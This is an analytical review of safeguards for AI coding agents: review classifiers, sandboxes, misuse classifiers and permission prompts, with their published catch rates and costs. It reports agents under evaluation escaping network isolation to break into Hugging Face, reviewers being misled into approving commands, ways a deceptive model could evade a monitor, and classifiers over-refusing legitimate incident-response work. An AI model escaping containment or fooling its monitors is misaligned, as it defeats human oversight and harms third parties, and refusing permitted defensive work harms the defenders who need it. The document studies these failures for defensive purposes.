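Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, examines actions that need approval, mainly requests from the agent to leave its sandbox. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but with a narrower task. When Trębacz and colleagues described it in April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. With this information, it could confirm that a job number came from a real list, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. But this access also exposes it to planted text and the agent's own justifications.

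After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside service. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall on prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Those decisions may be right, but the result depends partly on what OpenAI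 counts as serious harm.

Auto-review also caught 96.1% of sessions on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test. A session counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused at least one action in it, which is easier than refusing every dangerous action.

Auto-review's 90.3% on overeager actions and auto mode's 83% come from different tests, so they don't show that Auto-review is better. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 actions that agents had really attempted, while OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases, which may be easier or harder. With only 52 actions, auto mode's true rate on cases like Anthropic's could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. The data-theft results are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's 99.3% combines three kinds of attack and Anthropic's 94.3% covers only one.

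False alarm rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, while auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. But Auto-review's requests were all to cross a sandbox boundary, so they probably included a larger share of difficult cases. A fair comparison would test both reviewers on the same actions, with the same labels for what the user had authorised.

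Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found cases in which the reviewer "could be misled into approving commands without user approval". OpenAI was working on fixes but didn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also say the system doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

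### Newer results

In August 2026, Anthropic published several more tests of auto mode. None of them reused the 52 overeager actions, so they don't show how much the 17% has changed. Claude Code's default classifier has also changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

The largest test compared auto mode with people. Anthropic's research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and substituted a clearly dangerous command into one of each tester's permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The commands were also easier for the classifier to catch than the overeager actions, because they were obviously dangerous and didn't arise from the user's request.

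Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a repository was public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier had missed some attacks because it lacked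 information, which Anthropic can supply without giving it the agent's explanations.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the safeguards off. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves.

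Trajectory Labs' test is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with no restrictions to 5.83%, a drop of about 70%. That is far less than the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own test might suggest, although some of the harmful actions may not have required a review. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. The test also didn't cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI had released the week before Anthropic published. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wanted to see more independent confirmation.

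## Can a classifier tell a harmful purpose from a legitimate one?

Auto mode and Auto-review check whether the user authorised an action. An agent that deletes a shared branch while tidying a project, for example, has exceeded its authority even though the user's purpose was harmless. But a user can also authorise something harmful, either deliberately, as when a criminal asks an agent to write ransomware, or because someone has deceived them. AI companies therefore also run classifiers that check whether the work is acceptable, whoever asked for it.

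Purpose is especially hard to judge in computer security, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A defender may write one to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. The request and the code can be identical to an attacker's.

### The deceived employee

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs after a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt. According to Anthropic, the researcher's email looked like ordinary collaboration, and the prompt hid the harmful instruction among routine set-up steps. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't indicate how often a different prompt would succeed.

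A check based on the user's words could not flag the action, because it matched the request. The employee hadn't knowingly agreed to send credentials, but a classifier that receives only the text can't detect that someone else wrote it.

Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Some would, but a careful one might ask why a set-up step sends passwords to an unfamiliar server. Auto mode's hard block on sending secrets outside guards against the same risk.

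Limits on files and outgoing traffic would have applied no matter who wrote the instruction, because they check only the file or the destination. But Claude Code's default settings don't guarantee this protection. Even with the sandbox on, the network filter may ask the user about a new domain, and an employee who trusts the instructions might well approve it. The limits reliably protect against this kind of deception only if someone has already blocked the credentials folder or set the filter to refuse new domains without asking.

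### Sorting requests by type of work

The companies' misuse classifiers examine what a request would produce, so they could in principle stop harmful work that the user openly asks for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that check both the user's requests and the model's output. For the related models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. A document can therefore trigger a block even if the user's message is harmless. By contrast, Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier.

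Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
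| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate from harmful work in the high-risk category. Context here means who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A prompt rarely establishes either, because anyone can type that they have permission. Fable 5's classifiers therefore block the whole category, so they don't have to work out why someone wants an exploit. Anthropic plans to keep doing this until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

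Anthropic also blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones near the boundary get through. It calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Fable 5 and the two Opus models usually pass flagged cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, such as Opus 4.8, and notify the user. After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, unless the weaker model's own safeguards block the request too. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message may trigger the classifier again. On Anthropic's API, a flagged request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback.

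OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A slower reasoning model then compares the model's response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while it runs a separate check on whether to continue.

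OpenAI acts on accounts as well as single requests, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. If an account repeatedly tries to link exploits together, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, refuse its requests more strictly or ban it. A pattern like this is better evidence of purpose than any one message, though a professional tester's account could look much the same. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity through its API can lead to a temporary loss of access. If the customer hasn't given each of its users an identifier, the whole organisation can lose access.

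### What the published error rates measure

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws, and the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so the new classifier probably added little safety in return for the extra false alarms.

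In a broader test reported by The Hacker News (2026), an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests in single messages. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public techniques for getting around safeguards. Attacks spread over a longer conversation could be harder to stop.

Anthropic's main figure on false alarms is that fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions fell back to another model. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who treats it as a false-positive rate and objects that legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback far more often. Routine terms such as "CVEs", the public identifiers for known flaws, were enough to trigger it.

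Both accounts can be true. Suppose 2% of Fable 5 sessions involve security work. If few other sessions fell back, all of these could do so and the overall figure would still not exceed 5%. An average over all users is therefore very weak evidence of how often defenders are affected. Anthropic has since reported fewer false positives on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

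SecureBio measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's safeguards, but for biology. GPT-6 Astra allowed 17.1% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, about half the 33.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol allowed. However, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Hugging Face's investigation

By August 2026, defenders had complained that several companies' models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The best-documented case came in July, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

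According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyze the incident with leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face concluded that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

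The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model on their own computers, the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company.

Anthropic's list for Fable 5 puts log analysis and incident response under benign use, so the blocks on that work were probably false positives by Anthropic's own standards. They probably occurred because a log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack itself. A classifier that examines everything the model reads will find those commands whether the user wants to run them or understand them.

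Hugging Face called this an asymmetry, because usage policies restricted its investigators but not the attacker. The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing without its production misuse classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). The asymmetry would still exist if the attacker were an ordinary criminal, who could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face said its experience wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

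### Access for verified defenders

After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified security professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic both already had such programmes, so Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, overstated the problem when she complained that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). But a programme helps in an emergency only if the company has already joined or can join very quickly.

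OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate classifiers, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's results suggest how much ordinary users lose. With standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI intends to restrict much of this work for the general public, so the low figures don't only reflect errors, but a defender without approval still loses the model's help with it.

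Removing the classifiers barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most advanced requests, such as those for ways to bypass a login. The model completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, because it had itself learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
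| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photo of themselves. Organisations provide registration details, and those that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. Some work, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remains forbidden at every level.

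The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so even a two-day review could have taken up about half that time. Approved users may also still be blocked from doing permitted work. Anthropic lists incident response among the benign uses of Fable 5, and Defense Access permits it on other models, which suggests that Anthropic expects false alarms to keep interrupting this work.

### What an identity check can't settle

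Verification gives the company some of the context that a prompt lacks. A criminal can easily claim to work for a bank's security team, but would find it harder to produce the bank's registration details and an account on its domain. Verification also makes a particular person or organization accountable for misuse, which should deter many attackers.

However, it moves the judgement from the action to the person. Once Anthropic or OpenAI approves someone, it relaxes its safeguards for a range of future requests without knowing what they will be. OpenAI lists compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks from trusted users.

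Stronger logins address only the first of these. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, which makes an account harder to steal. But the employee in Anthropic's exercise was real, and a hardware key would have confirmed their identity. Reduced safeguards could make a similar deception more harmful. If someone misled a verified tester about who owned a system, the tester could direct an agent to attack a stranger's computers, and the agent would be less likely to refuse.

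For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Teams confirm this when they apply for access, long before an agent chooses a target. A classifier could check the target of each action only if someone had given it a list of the systems the test covered.

OpenAI leaves this work to the customer. Its documentation says that trusted access doesn't configure an agent's tools or environment, or define the scope of a test. It tells developers to compare each sensitive tool call with the approved scope, ask a person about uncertain cases and enforce separate limits on file and network access. Anthropic requires organisations to have controls on outgoing traffic for its two higher levels of access, but doesn't list them among the requirements for Defense Access. A verified defender at that level could therefore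 fall for the same trick as the employee and leak credentials, unless their organisation had restricted the agent's access to files or the network.

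## What does each restriction cost in useful work?

Limits on files and outgoing traffic can protect a deceived employee's credentials, but they also hinder tasks that need a credential or an unfamiliar website. Restrictions have five main drawbacks. They interrupt the user, take work to set up and maintain, delay the agent, make some tasks impossible, and can hide the agent's activity from a company's security staff.

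| | Interruptions | Set-up and upkeep | Delay | Impossible tasks | Lost visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Many | Little | The agent waits for each answer | Few | Little |
| Environment restrictions | Few, mostly requests to leave the sandbox | Each new tool or website | Slower starts, time spent on workarounds | Any that need something outside the boundary | Large with a virtual machine |
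| Action rules | One for each action under an "ask" rule | Writing and revising the rules | Almost none | Any that need a forbidden action | Little |
| Intent classifiers | Few | Describing which services to trust | A model call for each reviewed action | Few, because the agent can often find another way | Little |

### Human approval and attention

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it later reported 97%. Careful users would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% were harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

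Changes in people's behaviour are better evidence. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do seem to consider some requests carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the AI companies, found a similar pattern. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures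 may be worse. One interviewee said that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Each approval takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. The agent's wait for an answer usually takes longer. If an agent asks a question just after its user has gone home, it may do nothing until the next morning.

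### From 720 stops to 3

Anthropic measured an 84% reduction in permission prompts after adding a sandbox to Claude Code, so a user who would have answered 100 prompts would answer 16.

A reviewing model can handle most of the remaining requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex agents took inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
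| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent continued another way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review interrupted the user for only 3, which is 240 times fewer and close to OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is configured.

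The 84% and 200-fold reductions have different baselines. Anthropic compared the number of prompts with and without a sandbox, while OpenAI already had a sandbox and compared two ways of handling requests to leave it. Neither figure measures safety, since switching off every restriction would also reduce interruptions to zero.

Cursor's coding agent has a reviewer also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. OpenAI's reviewer refused 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%, and Anthropic's blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. These percentages don't show which reviewer is the least disruptive, because each has a different denominator.

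The choice between counting actions and counting chats makes a large difference. If a reviewer blocks each action with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in a session with n reviewed actions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.4% and n = 26, this comes to about 10%, so a reviewer that blocks well under 1% of actions can still affect one session in ten. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so Gusto's figure doesn't confirm the 0.4%.

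If each reviewed action in Cursor had a 4% chance of being blocked and each chat had 10 such actions, about 34% of chats would have at least one block. The share of chats interrupted is much lower, at 7%, partly because the agent is told why an action was blocked and can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting anyone. Many chats may also contain few reviewed actions.

The percentage of actions the reviewer blocks also depends on which actions reach it. Cursor's allowlists and sandbox settle many actions first, which probably leaves the reviewer with harder cases. If Cursor improved its sandbox, the reviewer might block a higher percentage of fewer actions, and users would notice fewer blocks. In OpenAI's snapshot, the 7 refusals are 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Gomes and McPeak also mention enterprise customers who previously had about 40% of actions blocked,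 but this can't be compared with the 7% figure, which is a percentage of chats.

Nearly all these figures on interruptions come from companies describing their own products. So does Vorwerck's statement that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The companies can measure real use on a scale that outsiders can't, but they also choose which ratio to publish.

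### Upkeep and delay

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer may not work until they do. Lists of permitted commands also need maintenance. Vorwerck reports that the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, described a tedious cycle of maintaining approved commands by hand, only to have the agent's combined commands rejected.

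With a classifier, the vendor does much of this work. Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use, along with synthetic dangerous cases. When they changed the categories it should recognise, they also had to update the test set. Customers still do some of the work. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

A classifier also delays each action it reviews, because it adds a model call before the action can run. Gomes and McPeak expected models with less reasoning to be faster, but some took longer to decide because they had difficulty interpreting the policy or the action. Claude Code avoids some of the delay by not reviewing edits inside the project folder.

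The agent's response to a restriction can take much longer than the check itself. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) compares four protections, each in a different scenario. A tool allowlist added 36 seconds of running time, while a content filter added 3,219 seconds (nearly 54 minutes) because the agent kept trying to work around the filtered material. A policy check reduced running time by 208 seconds because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

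### Tasks that fail or become impossible

*Permission Denied* gives the most detailed measurements of how environment restrictions affect task success and cost. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, limited the network to approved domains and made most of the file system read-only. It reduced success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

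The restrictions reduced Grok 4.5's success rate the least but raised its costs the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18 points. Comparing only success rates or only costs would therefore give a misleading picture of either agent.

The strictest policy made seven of the tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the limits on network access, files and some further privileges accounted for less than 2 of the 7.4 points lost. The benchmark normally gives agents full control of the machine, so its tasks probably depend on administrator rights more than everyday programming does.

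The restricted agents rarely gave up early. Most of the extra failures were attempts that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. The agents weren't told about the limits and discovered them only through error messages. Telling them beforehand might avoid some of this waste.

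A company can predict much of the loss before it uses an agent by running known solutions under the proposed policy. The agent is likely to do worse on the kinds of work where those solutions fail. Success fell by only 2 points, which chance could explain, on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, but by nearly 16 points on the 32 that needed a different solution.

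*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured both security and lost work in a small study with one model. When the agent ran in a sandbox without network access, the researchers observed no harm from their attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. Every failure the sandbox added was an upload it had blocked, so the size of the loss depended on how many uploads the researchers had included.

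When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that sent secrets to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa then added a check comparing each message with whole lines from files containing secrets. It blocked no harmless uploads but missed two attacks that sent only part of a line. In a separate test with one attack and one harmless report, a rule requiring the report to match an exact text stopped the attack but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. Allowing for those differences restored the harmless uploads and still stopped the attack. More precise rules can restore useful work without weakening protection, at least when someone knows in advance what the agent should send.

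Rules on what an agent may do also reduce the number of tasks it completes. CaMeL and Progent both had this effect in the refund tests, and even written rules that nothing enforced lowered Codex CLI's score.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic's first design for Cowork ran the agent's loop inside the VM, and startup failures made the product unusable. This was one of the design's drawbacks that a count of prompts would miss. The loop now runs outside the VM, so Claude can help the user fix these failures.

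MCP servers were also difficult to run inside the VM. Updates to the VM could break the software the servers depended on, administrators found the servers harder to audit, and some needed databases or other programs on the host computer. Anthropic therefore moved the servers out of the VM.

Running Cowork in a VM also reduced what companies' security staff could see. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software detects the VM as a single process and can't inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If a hijacked agent damaged the shared folder, the security team might learn what happened only from the logs.

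### How friction weakens security

When a restriction gets in the way of useful work, users can often remove it. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated Codex users switched to Full Access mode, which turns off the sandbox, or wrote rules that let far too many commands run outside it. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let the agent start a second Codex agent with no restrictions.

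Anthropic found the same habits among Claude Code users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The broad rules that auto mode suspends take effect again when the user leaves that mode.

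A poorly fitting sandbox can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A poor fit between the sandbox and the work contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to graphics hardware, and the software then offered to rerun the failed command without protection. Repeated offers pushed users to disable the sandbox altogether. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, which contributed to the misuse. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

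Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of harm or security flaws, so their counts don't measure how often friction leads to harm. But the reports show that a strict setting can leave a user less safe than a looser one the user would have kept.

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company built a sandbox instead of a more detailed rule system because users' allowlist entries gave the agent more access than Cursor wanted. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cautions that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

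Another approach postpones the user's review. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and asks for permission only when the agent tries to reach files that need it. Agents using YoloFS completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, as many as without it, and needed fewer responses from the user. YoloFS can undo edits and deletions but not the reading of a secret, so the user still has to decide beforehand whether to allow that.

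### Comparing restrictions at the same risk

Yan's experiment comes closest to a fair comparison of approval methods, because it measured protection and effort on the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's task and seven went beyond it. One group was asked to approve each action, another answered only the requests that a model forwarded, and a third wrote four rules in advance, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

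| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions. Participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those asked about every action, but they didn't reliably save time, and they blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group with a reviewing model also blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group asked about every action. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the difference came from people's answers.

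Even here, the groups accepted different amounts of risk, so the time they saved isn't directly comparable. A fairer test would run the same agent on the same mix of ordinary and dangerous tasks under each restriction. Researchers would adjust the restrictions until each let through the same amount of serious harm, then compare how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for such tests and recommends measuring attacks prevented, wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay and how well audit records are preserved. Researchers should also count computing costs and the hours spent on configuration.

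The test would also have to last long enough for users to tire of prompts and change their settings. Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode propose about 25% more code changes doesn't meet this standard. The developers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and the figure doesn't account for how much risk they took.

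## Do these restrictions hold up as agents become more capable?

Comparisons of restrictions go out of date because agents keep changing. A more capable agent misunderstands fewer requests and picks the wrong file or recipient less often, but it is also better at finding another way to finish a task when a restriction blocks the obvious one.

Companies also tend to give better agents more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have ruled out a year earlier. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but its wider access makes the average failure do 20 times as much damage. The expected damage would then double (1/10 × 20 = 2), even though the new model is more reliable.

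### How capability affects each kind of restriction

A sandbox stays the same while the agent inside it gets better at finding flaws. Even the best agent can't read a password that the operator kept out of the sandbox, but the sandbox also depends on isolation software, which can have undiscovered flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester of GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

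A list of forbidden commands is less effective against a more capable agent, which knows more ways to get the same effect without them. A short list of permitted actions should remain effective for longer, though the agent may find an unexpected use for one of them.

Intent classifiers can improve along with the agents, because a company can replace the classifier's model with a better one. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and what the user wanted. But a better classifier can't use facts it doesn't receive, and a more capable agent may write a more convincing explanation of a harmful action. The classifier also has to decide quickly, while the agent may have hours to look for something the classifier will accept.

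### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their network isolation and reached Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off its production misuse classifiers, which would have blocked that work. The agents also ran without Auto-review or the instructions Codex normally gives its agents, so the sandbox was the main barrier.

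The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation's tasks, some of which may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in messages to one another. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to probe the sandbox. In ordinary work, agents in *Permission Denied* responded to limits with workarounds that used a lot of resources instead of giving up. A more capable agent may do the same but find workarounds that the operator never considered.

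Training had encouraged this by rewarding some agents for completing tasks with tools or access that OpenAI hadn't meant them to use. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Fixing one weakness didn't contain the agents for long. OpenAI took an affected system offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it had identified and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by a different route the next day.

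Monitoring didn't stop them either. An alert led staff to one of these evaluations on 27 June, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

### OpenAI's tests of its production safeguards

OpenAI then ran preliminary experiments with Auto-review, a production safeguard that normally checks requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

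OpenAI also built a new evaluation to measure how often agents attack systems outside the scope of their task. It compared the simple instructions it gives research models with the Codex software and its production instructions, which tell the agent to stay within bounds. With the production setup, the rate of these attacks could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. The remaining risk depends on that baseline. If agents attacked such systems in 20% of runs at baseline, they could still do so in up to 1 run in 500 with the production setup.

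The reduction is large, even though it came partly from instructions, which can't block actions. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what the agents had done and which actions to look for.

The Auto-review test also used records of past runs that had no reviewer, so the agents couldn't respond to a refusal. In live use, a refusal might have ended the attempt, because Codex stops an agent's turn after three refusals in a row. It might also have led the agent to try something the reviewer would miss. The records therefore don't show how well Auto-review would do against agents that were trying to get past it.

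Flagging most dangerous actions can still be very effective against an attack with several steps, because every necessary step has to get through. Suppose an attack has three such steps and the reviewer catches each with a probability of 80%. If its errors are independent, the chance of missing all three is:

(1 − 0.8)³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

At that rate, 500 attempts would produce about four successful attacks. The reviewer's errors probably wouldn't be independent, since an explanation that misleads the reviewer at one step could also mislead it at the next. OpenAI's agents also shared what they learned, so one agent's success could have helped many others.

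An agent that found a flaw it could exploit from inside the sandbox might also never make a request that Auto-review could refuse.

OpenAI says its misuse classifiers would also have flagged the models' work on the high-risk tasks. In a product, this would probably have stopped the agents before they had any reason to look for a way out. But the classifiers would have flagged the work because its subject was hacking, so they might miss an agent that crossed a boundary while repairing a spreadsheet.

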